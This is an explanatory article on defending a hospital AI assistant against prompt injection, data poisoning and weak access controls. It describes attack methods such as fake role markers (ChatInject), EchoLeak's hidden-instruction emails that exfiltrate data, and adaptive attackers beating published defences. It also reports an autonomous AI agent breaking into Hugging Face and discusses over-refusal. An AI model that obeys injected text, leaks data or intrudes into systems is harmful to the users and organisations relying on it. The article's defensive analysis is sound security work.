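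In 2026, Jakob Schuster and colleagues gave 13 open models conflicting claims and found that the models chose the version attributed to a government or a newspaper more often than one attributed to a private person or to social media. Repeating the claim from the less established source was enough to reverse this preference, so a fake think tank with a hundred reports would have the same advantage from repetition.

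Researchers assign the source names in these experiments, so the results also show what a forged source line can do. A model cannot check this line, so a sales leaflet with the pharmacy committee's name typed at the top gets whatever weight the model gives the committee's own documents. The line is therefore useful only if software outside the document writes it, based on something like a verified signature, and removes any competing source line from the text. Even when the line is correct, the model may still favor a passage that better matches the question.

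### Instructions and data in one sequence

Authority over the model's actions is just as hard to mark, because the model receives all its input as one stream of tokens. The medication assistant's software puts a role marker before each part: the hospital's standing instructions (the system message), the pharmacist's question (the user message) and the retrieved documents (the tool message). These markers are special tokens that nobody should be able to produce by ordinary typing, but the model processes them like any other token and responds to them differently only because of its training.

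OpenAI's *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), by Eric Wallace and colleagues, argued that models often gave a developer's system message the same priority as text from untrusted users and third parties. It proposed training models to rank instructions by role. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) adds that ordinary training now teaches some of this ranking without being designed to, because much recent training data consists of conversations with marked roles, in which the assistant nearly always follows the system message.

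The more strongly a model ties a text's influence to its role marker, the more damage a wrong marker can do. In the ChatInject attack, a tool's output contains fake role markers that make it look more privileged than it is. A hospital's software could accidentally cause a similar problem by copying a summary of a patient's email into the system message. The model would then give the patient's words the influence it has learned to give the hospital's.

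In 2024, Sizhe Chen and colleagues proposed structured queries, which combine reserved markers with training. The software reserves certain tokens to separate the instruction from the data and deletes any imitation of them from the data. The developer also fine-tunes the model on examples in which the data contain an extra command and the answer ignores it. Chen and colleagues' later method, SecAlign, uses preference training. Given an input with an injected command, the model learns to prefer an answer that completes the user's task over one that obeys the injection.

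Another approach changes how the model represents the data. A model first turns each token into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposal by Tong Wu and colleagues to learn an additional embedding for each role and add it to the embedding of every token in that role's text. The word "cancel" then has a different embedding in a system message than in an email. An attacker cannot produce this signal by typing, because the software assigns it, but the model still has to learn how to use it.

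A developer can also strengthen the influence of privileged text while the model runs. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that edits the stored values through which earlier tokens influence later ones. It finds where low-priority text outweighs the system message, then scales up the values for the privileged text and scales down those for the conflicting text. In controlled conflicts, models with 7 to 70 billion parameters followed the higher-ranking instruction less than 18% of the time in the worst cases without the edits, and up to 92% of the time with them. The method needs access to the model's internal values, so a hospital that rents a closed model could not apply it.

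### Training a model to rank instructions

OpenAI's 2024 work used GPT-3.5 Turbo, three priority levels and models as judges, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new training dataset teaches AI models which instructions to trust*. Guo and colleagues, also at OpenAI, use four levels (system, developer, user and tool) and replace the judges with short programs.

They define the hierarchy as a narrowing set of acceptable responses. Let B₀ be all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the responses that satisfy the instructions of role i, counting down from the system message. Then

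Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one response is in both sets, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

Suppose the system message forbids doses above those in the hospital's table, the pharmacist asks for a one-sentence answer, and a retrieved email contains an instruction to double the table's dose. The model can follow the first two instructions with any one-sentence answer that stays within the table. No such answer would also follow the email's instruction, so the model should ignore that instruction.

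This rule fails if the email instead asks the assistant to forward the patient's record to an outside address. The assistant can do that without breaking either of the other instructions, so the rule, read literally, requires it to comply. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which puts data and tool outputs at the lowest of five levels, also requires a model to follow both instructions when they are compatible. A hospital using such a model should state in the system message that retrieved text may supply facts but may not request actions.

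In one of the tasks Guo and colleagues use to teach the ranking, a high-priority message requires the response to include the word "kiwi". A second model, acting as the attacker, writes a lower-priority message meant to make the first model leave the word out. The attacker can test a limited number of drafts on the current version of the first model and revise them. The first model then answers the final draft several times, and a program rewards each answer that contains "kiwi". Because the program checks only the high-priority instruction, it scores answers correctly whatever the attacker writes.

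In tasks about keeping a secret, a model could earn the same reward by refusing every request that mentions a password. Guo and colleagues therefore added tasks in which the high-priority message says the password is not confidential. A model fails these tasks if it refuses to reveal the password.

Training GPT-5-Mini in this way raised its average score on 16 tests of robustness from 84.1% to 94.1%. Its score rose from 83% to 95% on conflicts between user and developer, but stayed at 86% on conflicts between developer and system. Resistance to injected commands rose from 44% to 100% on OpenAI's internal test and from 88% to 91% on an outside one, CyberSecEval 2. The trained model also did better against fake system messages that gave authority to the attacker, although its training did not include that type of attack.

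*Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) describes a similar method in which the model first reasons about whether the instructions conflict. For training, another model rewrote half of the user messages to contradict the system message. The trained model performed about 20 percentage points better when instructions conflicted, and attacks succeeded up to 20 points less often. Guo and colleagues object that the attacks in this dataset are fixed and that the dataset is more likely to teach a model to refuse too much.

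Four or five levels may be too few for an agent that reads from dozens of places. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes marking any stretch of text, even part of a message, with a privilege number, under a standing rule that the model follows the instruction with the lower number when two conflict. The hospital could then rank the pharmacy committee above a ward's notes. But these numbers are ordinary text, so the software would have to remove any that arrived inside a document.

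### Injection rates at the leading companies

The security firm Gray Swan measures prompt injection with a benchmark built from public competitions, where people tried to get AI agents to do harmful things such as leaking data or making payments. The benchmark's current version has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, chosen because they worked on many models. Anthropic reports the results in its September 2026 system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for Claude Fable 5.1.

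An attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 0.1% of scenarios with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. With 15 attempts, the success rate was 4.8% against Claude Opus 5 and 9.2% against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most robust model from another company. Most models from other companies had rates between 24% and 53%. For Fable 5.1, the rate with 15 attempts was 4.1% when it operated a computer through the screen, 0.3% when it wrote code and zero when it called other tools.

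If every attempt succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Fable 5.1's unrounded success rate was about 0.07% per attempt (five successes in 7,124). The formula then gives 1.0% for 15 attempts, which matches Gray Swan's measurement. The formula fails for older models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. The formula uses the single-attempt rate to predict 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. The measured rate for 100 attempts is much lower than predicted, which suggests that attacks succeeded easily in some scenarios and almost never in others. An average rate is therefore a poor guide to how often attacks would succeed against a particular hospital's set-up.

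Results also differed widely between settings in February 2026. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a coding environment without added safeguards. When it operated a computer through the screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%.

### Why fixed tests overstate protection

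Benchmarks usually measure the average success rate of known attacks, but an attacker can choose the one that works best. If a defence stops 99 of 100 known attacks, the average attack success rate is 1%, yet an attacker who can try all 100 will get through. Attackers can also write new text after seeing how the defence responds, which a fixed list of attacks does not test.

In October 2025, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using both people and optimization software to adapt attacks to each defence. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Structured queries and a later version of SecAlign were among the defences that failed.

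In Anthropic's own tests, the success of attacks depended heavily on the attacker. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker against earlier Claude models on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. It then trained a stronger attacker, for longer and on more varied attacks, and ran it on the same scenarios. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, with the number of scenarios broken at least once in brackets. All the models reasoned before acting. The last column gives results with probes added, which are separate checks that inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them.

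| Model | Older attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7) | 19.47% (36) | 15.76% (35) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% (27) | 90.93% (40) | 18.21% (40) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% (31) | 86.87% (40) | 34.09% (39) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31) | 56.87% (38) | 12.80% (36) |

The models were the same in the first two columns, but the rate for Opus 5 rose more than thirtyfold. Opus 5 looked safer than Fable 5.1 against the older attacker but much less safe against the stronger one.

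Fable 5.1's figures include responses from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, because Anthropic's software passes requests that look like hacking to that model. All the successful attacks in the stronger test came through Opus 4.8's responses. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. That is encouraging, but the software may have diverted the strongest attacks before they reached Fable 5.1. In any case, a hospital using the system would be exposed to the weaknesses of whichever model answered.

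Even adding more fixed attacks to a benchmark can change a result. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported in July 2026 that Opus 5 failed 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. By September, the benchmark had nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and the rate was 4.8%. The September figure includes requests that went to older models, which may explain some of the difference.

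The same caution applies to Anthropic's best result. In 110 browser scenarios with ten attempts each, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 29 times without safeguards and never with Anthropic's full set of safeguards, which also blocks dangerous actions. But Anthropic's testers developed these attacks against an earlier model, Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to Fable 5.1 or to the safeguards. OpenAI's perfect score on its internal injection test also came from a fixed set of attacks. When Guo and colleagues trained an attacker against their improved model, the attacker's success rate started low and kept climbing.

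### What a lower success rate buys

Anthropic calls its coding test deliberately permissive. The attacker practised on the same scenarios the test used and had 200 attempts at each. A real attacker usually doesn't know how a hospital has set up its assistant, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. On this view, a defence is worth having if it makes attacks take more time and resources, even if a determined attacker can still get through.

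Guo and colleagues' test with human attackers supports this. They hired 127 remote workers to attack their models and let the workers refine each attack as often as they liked. For each combination of model and task type, the workers who succeeded shared a bounty, usually US$510. The monitor in the last row is a second copy of the model, which checks each response for violations of the hierarchy.

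| Model | Tasks broken | Average attempts per task | Attempts per broken task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 36.2% | 33 | 91 |
| After training on the hierarchy | 11.7% | 52 | 448 |
| After training, with a monitor | 7.1% | 43 | 607 |

The last column divides all the attempts by the number of tasks broken. Training raised this figure about fivefold. The monitor's additional benefit is less certain, since the last two rows differ by about 12 tasks out of more than 260, which could be due to chance.

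The need for many attempts is a weaker protection if one successful text can be reused. An attacker could make 600 attempts on a private copy of a commercial assistant, where no hospital would notice, and then send the successful text to every customer. Anthropic points out that the same email can go to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that follows it. The attacks that its testers developed against Opus 4.7 still worked on newer models when the safeguards were off. The need for many attempts therefore protects a hospital best when its set-up differs from the one the attacker practised on and when someone notices failed attempts.

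### Legitimate instructions that a model ignores

A model could avoid prompt injection by ignoring every instruction outside the system message, but it would be useless. Willison notes in *The Instruction Hierarchy* that OpenAI rejected this approach for untrusted text in its 2024 work because some instructions in such text are harmless, and refusing them all may give users a worse experience. OpenAI instead intended the model to judge whether a lower-ranking instruction supports or conflicts with the higher-ranking ones.

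Guo and colleagues also trained a model without the tasks that penalize needless refusals. Average robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the score on harmless requests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and helpfulness on safety-related conversations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%. A vendor that advertised only robustness would therefore have a reason to choose the less helpful model.

Even with those tasks included, training lowered GPT-5-Mini's win rate against an older OpenAI model on typical ChatGPT questions from 71% to 66%, and a measure of how well users like its style fell from 0.46 to 0.40. Its science and mathematics scores barely changed. Guo and colleagues also tested extra defenses, such as repeating the system message after the untrusted text. These helped the original model, but on the trained model they reduced general ability more than they improved robustness, and some made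 both worse.

The difficulty is greater in medicine because so much medical text consists of instructions. The assistant is supposed to apply a guideline's rule to halve the dose when kidney function is poor. A letter from another hospital that says "stop the ibuprofen" is a command from an untrusted channel, but it may also be the most important fact in the patient's file. The assistant should show that sentence to the pharmacist, but should not cancel the ibuprofen order on the letter's authority. Guo and colleagues' tests for needless refusal mostly use harmless requests for things like passwords and PINs, so a good score on them would not show that a model handles such a letter correctly.

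## Who may read and change the data, and do access controls hold?

Access controls are checks in which ordinary software looks up an account's permissions before letting it read or change anything. For example, a hospital's assistant might read "stop the ibuprofen" in an outside letter and mistake this information for a command. If the assistant's account has no permission to cancel orders, the ordering system will block the cancellation. This protection doesn't depend on the model's judgement, but someone must have granted the right permissions.

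### Who may write

Data are only as trustworthy as the least trusted person or program that can change them, which is why the Biba rules restrict writing. Least privilege means giving each account only the permissions its work requires. Separation of duties divides a change between people, so that nobody can complete it alone. Logged approval adds a record of who proposed the change, who approved it and exactly which version they approved. For the medication assistant, the hospital and its vendor might divide the work like this:

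| Data | Who may propose a change | Who must approve it |
|---|---|---|
| Drug guidelines in the document store | The pharmacist responsible for that drug | A second pharmacist on the committee |
| Annotation labels | The annotator assigned to the batch | A reviewer who labelled none of it |
| A new training dataset | The vendor's data team | A clinician and an engineer from other teams |
| The system prompt | The assistant's developers | A second developer and a pharmacist |

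The assistant is not listed in either column, so an injected command could not make it change any of these. It does write its own memories, and Amazon Web Services' *Security considerations for data in generative AI* recommends strict access controls on those too. The NSA advises applying the same security standards to user feedback, such as clinicians' ratings, as to training data.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the first two practices can help. Suppose each employee has a 2% chance of being dishonest or having a stolen password. If 40 people can each change the system prompt alone, the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or 55%. Cutting the list to three people reduces it to 6%. If two of those three must agree to every change, an attacker needs two compromised accounts, and the chance falls to about 0.1%. This assumes the accounts are compromised independently,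 which is untrue if the approver never reads the changes or if both people share an administrator password.

Employees also need less preparation than outsiders, who must learn how a document store works and then find a way to get a file into it. Ward and Harguess (2025), in *Adversarial Threat Vectors and Risk Mitigation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, point out that an insider can skip those steps, and that an employee who uploads an unchecked file in good faith skips them too.

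Stolen credentials can give an outsider the same advantage. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an autonomous AI agent broke into part of the company's systems and gained access to some internal datasets and several service credentials. The company found no evidence that the intruder had altered public models or datasets. Whether an intruder can alter data with a stolen credential depends on what that credential permits, which is a reason to give services as few write permissions as possible.

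### Sabotage at ByteDance

In October 2024 ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for "maliciously interfering" with the training of an AI model (BBC, *TikTok owner sacks intern for sabotaging AI project*). The company rejected rumours that the sabotage had affected more than 8,000 processors and cost tens of millions of dollars. According to the South China Morning Post's report on the company's lawsuit, ByteDance accused the intern in an internal notice of tampering with code because he was unhappy with how the team shared its resources.

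Accounts of the sabotage still differ. The former intern, Tian Keyu, said on a podcast in October 2026 that he had interfered about five times in ten days, and only with the jobs of one colleague, who had been stopping other people's programs. Former teammates responded with a document describing about four months of disruption to two projects, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). A court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and rejected ByteDance's claim for 8 million yuan in damages. ByteDance has appealed.

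快科技's *被字节开除的田柯宇称“模型投毒”为朴素的正义* (2026) gives more of the teammates' account and cautions that it is one side's allegation. The teammates say that someone altered one component's weights in a shared directory, and that an image-generation project kept failing until its author downloaded a fresh copy from Hugging Face. They say that scripts later used administrator rights to replace files in PyTorch, the software that ran the training, and then restored the files' original modification times so that the failures looked random.

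On 30 July 2024 a team member happened to notice altered code in the part of PyTorch that feeds training data to the model. 凤凰网科技 reports that the login records showed only Tian and the machine's owner had used it.

If the teammates are right, stricter write permissions would have prevented most of this. Only a maintainer should have been able to change the shared directory, and interns should not have had administrator rights on machines that other people used for training. Comparing the shared weights with the published hash would have exposed the first alteration immediately, whatever the file's date. A hash of the training dataset would not have helped with the later alterations, because altered loading code can change what a model trains on without changing the stored data.

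The login records led to a suspect only after somebody had found the altered code. The teammates also say Tian attended the meetings held to find the fault. Separation of duties should therefore extend to investigations, which people outside the affected team can lead.

On Tian's own account, a simpler control would have been enough. If only a job's owner and a named administrator could stop it, Tian could not have stopped his colleague's jobs, nor could the colleague have stopped anyone else's. An industry insider quoted in Yicai's *[Fact Check] TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training* also blamed a lack of "permission isolation", but said that monitoring for abuse requires significant investment and coordination between departments.

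In another Chinese case, reported in IT之家's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026), a company moved one department's data to new servers and told the staff that they could no longer use the old ones. Everyone acknowledged the message, but their passwords still worked. In September 2024 an engineer logged in to the old servers, opened another department's folder and ran a command to delete everything in it. The command ran for more than 17 hours and affected about 89 terabytes, including models and their training data. A court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison.

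Closing the old accounts on the day of the move would have prevented this. Applying least privilege would also have prevented it, because the engineer had no need to delete another department's files even while his account was valid.

### An unreviewed change to Grok

A change to a system prompt requires no training and can affect every user within minutes. On 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. Grok then began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI's statement, reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, called the change unauthorized and admitted that someone had circumvented the company's review process for prompt changes.

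xAI therefore had separation of duties on paper, but its software evidently accepted a prompt that nobody had reviewed. To enforce the rule, the reviewer can sign the hash of the approved prompt, and the production system can refuse to load any prompt without a valid signature from someone other than its author. Whoever can switch off that check can still bypass it, so changing the check should itself require two people.

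xAI promised extra checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, a 24-hour monitoring team, and publication of Grok's prompts on GitHub. Publishing the prompts might help outsiders notice a bad change, but only if the published prompt is the one in use. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorized change for an incident that February, so the company had had three months to fix the weakness.

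xAI did not say who made the change. Grok itself posted that a "rogue employee" was responsible, but a chatbot's reply is no evidence of what an internal investigation found.

### How a document search applies permissions

Least privilege for reading means an assistant should retrieve only what the person asking may see, as AWS recommends. Retrieval makes this harder because the indexing software has to read every document and copies its text into a separate index, where the original folder's permissions no longer protect it.

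The software therefore has to copy the permissions too. When it reads a file, it also reads the access list, which names the people and groups who may open the file, and attaches that list to every passage it cuts from the file. When someone asks a question, the software confirms who they are, looks up their groups and allows only passages whose lists include them or one of their groups. It has to do this before the model receives the text, because once a forbidden passage is in the prompt, keeping it out of the answer depends on the model.

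Suppose a nurse and a senior pharmacist both ask, "What went wrong with the heparin doses in May?" The assistant gives the model the three best passages. The nurse belongs only to the "all staff" group, while the pharmacist also belongs to "pharmacy" and "incident review".

| Passage | Similarity to the question | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| A. Incident report | 0.91 | Incident review |
| B. Interview notes from the investigation | 0.88 | Incident review |
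| C. Pharmacy committee minutes | 0.84 | Pharmacy |
| D. Revised heparin guideline | 0.80 | All staff |
| E. Notice about look-alike heparin packs | 0.74 | All staff |
| F. Heparin training slides | 0.69 | All staff |

The pharmacist receives A, B and C. The nurse's results depend on whether the software filters before or after searching. If it filters first, it searches only D, E and F and returns all three. If it searches first, it finds A, B and C, removes them all and returns nothing, although three useful passages were available.

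Software that filters out passages a user may not read after the search can fetch more candidates to make up for those it removes. If the user may read a share r of the best matches, the search must fetch about k/r passages to leave k. To leave three, it must fetch about six for a user who may read half of the matches and about 150 for one who may read 2%.

Filtering first avoids this waste but can make the search less reliable. Large indexes link each passage to similar ones, so a search can save time by following the links instead of checking every passage. A filter that excludes most passages can break these links, so the search takes longer or misses good matches.

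A poorly designed filter can also reveal that a document exists. If the assistant tells the nurse that it has withheld three documents about heparin errors, she learns that there is probably an investigation.

### When permissions change

The copied access lists go out of date. Suppose the hospital restricts the committee minutes to three named people at 9 a.m., and the index next updates at 2 a.m. For 17 hours, the assistant will keep using the minutes to answer questions from anyone in the pharmacy group. Removing one pharmacist from the group takes effect sooner if the software looks up group membership each time someone asks a question.

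A second check can close most of this gap. Just before passing the chosen passages to the model, the software checks in the original document system whether this user may still open each file. Three passages require at most three extra lookups per question. The check catches permissions that the hospital has withdrawn, but a newly permitted document still won't appear until the index updates. The check also doesn't remove information from saved conversations or from the assistant's saved memories.

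Answers need their own permissions for the same reason. NSA advises generally giving an AI system's output the same classification as its input. If the pharmacist's answer draws on both the incident report and the committee minutes, only people who may read both should be able to open it. But if she pastes the answer into an email, the documents' access lists do not automatically apply to the email.

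### The confused deputy

In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler (a program that translates source code) that had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. A user told it to save output under the name of a billing file in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the company's billing records. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it used its own permissions on behalf of someone who lacked them.

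The medication assistant would be a confused deputy if it searched with the indexing software's account, which can read everything. The nurse could then read the incident report by asking about it. The standard remedy is for the assistant to act with the rights of the person asking, so that every search or change is checked against that person's permissions.

This remedy is incomplete because the person asking may not have written all the instructions the model follows. In June 2025, for example, the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which uses an employee's emails and files to answer questions. An outsider could send the employee an email with hidden instructions, and if the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, the search could retrieve that email. The model could then put private information into a web address that the employee's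 software loaded without a click, sending the information to the attacker. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected.

In EchoLeak, Copilot's permission check worked as designed, since Copilot read only what the employee was allowed to read. But Copilot used the employee's rights on behalf of the email's sender. The system lacked an enforced trust label to mark the email as outside text and stop it from influencing where private data went. Microsoft had a filter for injected instructions, but Aim's message got past it.

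An earlier study, ConfusedPilot, concerned insiders. In 2024 Ayush RoyChowdhury and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin showed that an employee who could save a file in a shared folder could make Copilot repeat false information and disregard genuine documents. The employee was allowed to write the file and colleagues were allowed to read it, so again no permission was wrong. The file lacked a trust label distinguishing it from authoritative documents. Copilot could also keep using a deleted document for a time because the system still held a stored copy, so in that case the label was right but the system did not enforce the change.

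### A correct label that Copilot ignored

An organization can give an email a sensitivity label such as "Confidential" and set a rule that Copilot must not process anything with that label. In early 2026, Copilot Chat used labelled emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders even though the labels and the rule were correct. Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes Microsoft's notice, in which the company blamed a "code issue". Customers reported the fault on 21 January, and Microsoft was still distributing the fix on 10 February.

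Microsoft told ITPro that the Copilot bug gave nobody access to information they were not already authorized to see (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*). The user had written the affected emails, so this was a much smaller failure than showing one employee another's mail. It still mattered to organizations whose rules were meant to keep confidential text out of AI processing altogether. A summary can also lose the original email's label when the user copies the summary into another document.

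Office 365 IT Pros tested the repaired system with a labelled email about an invented "Project Bunny". Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the contents. This reply is harmless when the user wrote the email, but giving it to other people would reveal that the project existed. A hospital could run a similar test after every software update by putting a harmless labelled message in each folder, then using several accounts to ask about them.

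Such tests need to cover every product, since the same label can have different effects in each. Briefly's *Copilot Chat bug bypasses DLP on 'Confidential' email* quotes Microsoft documentation on a label setting that excludes content from Copilot in certain Office programs but leaves it available to Copilot in Teams and to Copilot Chat. An employee who sees "Confidential" on a document would have no reason to expect this difference.

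Enforcing permissions correctly also doesn't help when they are too broad. If someone shared the incident report with all staff years ago, the nurse will pass every access check, and the assistant will find the report far more easily than she would by browsing. For SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, Office 365 IT Pros recommends a feature that hides entire sites with sensitive material from Copilot. This gives the hospital time to correct individual access lists.

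### Permissions inside a model's weights

A search can apply permissions because each passage is a separate item with its own access list. In training, however, every document adjusts many of the same weights, and the model uses those weights to answer every question, so software cannot switch off one document's influence for one user.

Anyone who can query a model may be able to extract text it has memorized. This happened in Furukawa and Oprea's experiment even without planted examples. The safest policy is to fine-tune a shared model only on documents that all of its users may read. If the nurse and the pharmacist use the same model, the incident report should stay in the document store and out of the fine-tuning data.

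Some researchers have tried to restore the separation by training a different adapter, a set of weights that LoRA fine-tuning adds to a model, for each permission group. For a square table of weights with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 16 (a setting that determines its size) contains 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers. That is 0.8% of the 16.8 million in the table, so a hospital could easily store an adapter for each group.

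William Fleshman and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University proposed such a system, AdapterSwap, in 2024. Ordinary software checks the user's permissions and loads only adapters trained on data that the user may read. The nurse's questions never reach weights trained on the incident report, so the protection does not depend on the model withholding the report's contents. To delete a document, the developer retrains only the adapter that was trained on it.

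People who belong to several groups complicate this. In 2025 Bargav Jayaraman and colleagues at Oracle compared ways of serving them, including merging the adapters for their groups and training one adapter on the groups' combined data. Merging takes little compute, but the adapters can interfere with each other. Training on combined data avoids that, but ten groups could require as many as 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 adapters, one for each possible combination.

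Adapters also make it slow to change permissions. If the hospital revokes the pharmacy group's access to the committee minutes, a document search needs only a new access list. With adapters, the developer must retrain the group's adapter without the minutes. Until then, the developer must either disable the adapter or let the group keep its access.

### Asking the model to enforce roles

A simpler design gives the model all the data, tells it the user's role and asks it to withhold anything that role is not allowed to see. Debdeep Sanyal and colleagues tested whether models can do this in 2025 with OrgAccess, a benchmark of invented employees and permissions. On its hardest questions, which combined five permissions, GPT-4.1 had an F1 score of only 0.27.

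Kung-Hsiang Huang and colleagues at Salesforce found that AI agents doing customer-service and sales work showed almost no awareness of confidentiality by default. Telling the agents to protect confidential data helped, but often made them worse at their tasks.

Those models are now old, and current ones would probably do better. But if an organization's staff ask 1,000 forbidden questions a day, a model that wrongly answers one in 1,000 would still leak something about once a day. A filter that runs before the model can also have faults, as Copilot's did, but engineers can find the faulty rule and test the correction. Users also can't persuade a filter to make an exception, whereas they may convince a model that an emergency justifies one.

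### How many organizations have these controls?

No independently funded survey appears to have counted how many organizations filter retrieved documents by permission or require a second person to approve prompt changes. The best-known figure comes from the 2025 edition of *Cost of a Data Breach*, a Ponemon Institute study of 600 organizations that had suffered data breaches. IBM, which sells security products, paid for the research. Of the 600 organizations, 13% reported a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of that group lacked proper access controls for AI.

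The 97% therefore describes about 78 organizations. It can't show how common the controls are elsewhere, or whether organizations without an AI breach were more likely to have them.

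## Can trust labels be enforced outside the model?

EchoLeak was possible because nothing stopped an outsider's email from influencing where Copilot sent private data. Information-flow control addresses this gap with software outside the model. The software labels every piece of data, copies the label to anything produced from that data, and blocks any action whose inputs are not trusted enough. The email may still mislead the model, but the software controls whether the action goes ahead.

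### How labels follow the data

Most such systems use two trust levels, trusted and untrusted, and give each result the lowest level among its inputs. If a model writes a sentence after reading a trusted guideline and an untrusted email, the sentence is untrusted even if it only repeats the guideline, because the software can't determine which words influenced the model.

Secrecy labels combine in a similar way, so only people who may read every source may read the result.

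Before each tool call, the software checks the labels against a policy. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses two basic policies. The first allows an action with consequences, such as a payment, only if the decision to take it and its inputs are trusted. The second allows data to be sent out only if every recipient is permitted to read it. A developer can apply one or both policies to a tool and can exempt less important inputs, such as the text of a message.

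### An invoice in an email

Suppose a clerk in the hospital's finance office tells an assistant to pay this month's emailed invoice from Northgate Linen. The hospital's policy requires the decision to pay and the account number to come from trusted sources. The amount may come from the invoice if it is no higher than the amount on the hospital's own order.

| Value | Source | Trust label |
|---|---|---|
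| Decision to pay Northgate | The clerk's request | Trusted |
| Account ending 4471 | The invoice | Untrusted |
| Account ending 2086 | The hospital's supplier register | Trusted |
| Amount, £1,840 | The invoice | Untrusted, but within the order |

The software lets the assistant pay the account in the register but blocks any payment to the account on the invoice, whether the invoice is forged or genuine. If Northgate has really changed banks, someone has to update the register before the assistant can pay the new account. If the register is wrong, the software will approve a payment to the wrong account.

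The assistant also has to search the register for the name the clerk typed. If it searched for a name copied from the email, the sender would have chosen which entry the search returned, so the account would be untrusted too.

Once a model has read an untrusted email, everything it writes is also untrusted, including its decision to make a payment. Software that enforces trust labels would therefore block the payment even if it were going to the right account. MITRE's low-water mark policy had the same drawback in the 1970s. The two best-known systems, CaMeL and FIDES, avoid it by keeping the email away from the model that makes the decisions.

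### CaMeL

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) uses two models, a design that Simon Willison proposed in 2023. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system works. The privileged model receives the clerk's request and a list of tools, but no emails. It writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. For the invoice, the program would fetch the email, extract the amount, look up Northgate's account in the register and make the payment.

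An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. When the program needs something from the email, the interpreter passes the text to the quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value in the form the program requested, such as an amount. The interpreter stores the value with a record of its sources and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy function checks the tool, its inputs and their labels, and allows or refuses the call.

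A sentence planted in the invoice could make the quarantined model return the wrong amount, which the policy would then check against the order. The sentence could not add a second payment, because the privileged model finished writing the program before either model received the email.

Using two models is not enough without the labels. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives an example in which the quarantined model drafts a reply to an email and has access to the user's private notes. An instruction in the email makes it quote the notes, and the plan then sends the reply. If the interpreter labels the notes as private, the draft gets the same label, and the software can stop it from being sent.

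Because the privileged model plans without seeing any data, it needs the format of each tool's output in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, reports that the agents completed a reasonable share of tasks only when the tool descriptions included these formats.

CaMeL also applies its policies to one call at a time, so they can't easily express a rule about the whole job, such as "every payment must follow an approval". Nikolaou and colleagues check the entire program before any tool runs. If some path through the program breaks a rule, the checker returns that path so the privileged model can repair the program. The checker treats every loop as if it might run any number of times, so it rejects some safe programs.

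### FIDES

In Microsoft's FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues, the planning model chooses each tool call after seeing the previous result. But when a result is less trusted than what the planner has read so far, the software stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can still pass the variable to another tool, for example to forward an email it has never read.

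The planner can read a variable's contents directly, but everything it does afterwards is then untrusted. Alternatively, it can query a quarantined model and restrict the answer to a form such as yes or no. A policy may let the planner read that answer and still act, because one word is too short to carry an instruction. The software checks the labels on the call and on each input immediately before the tool runs.

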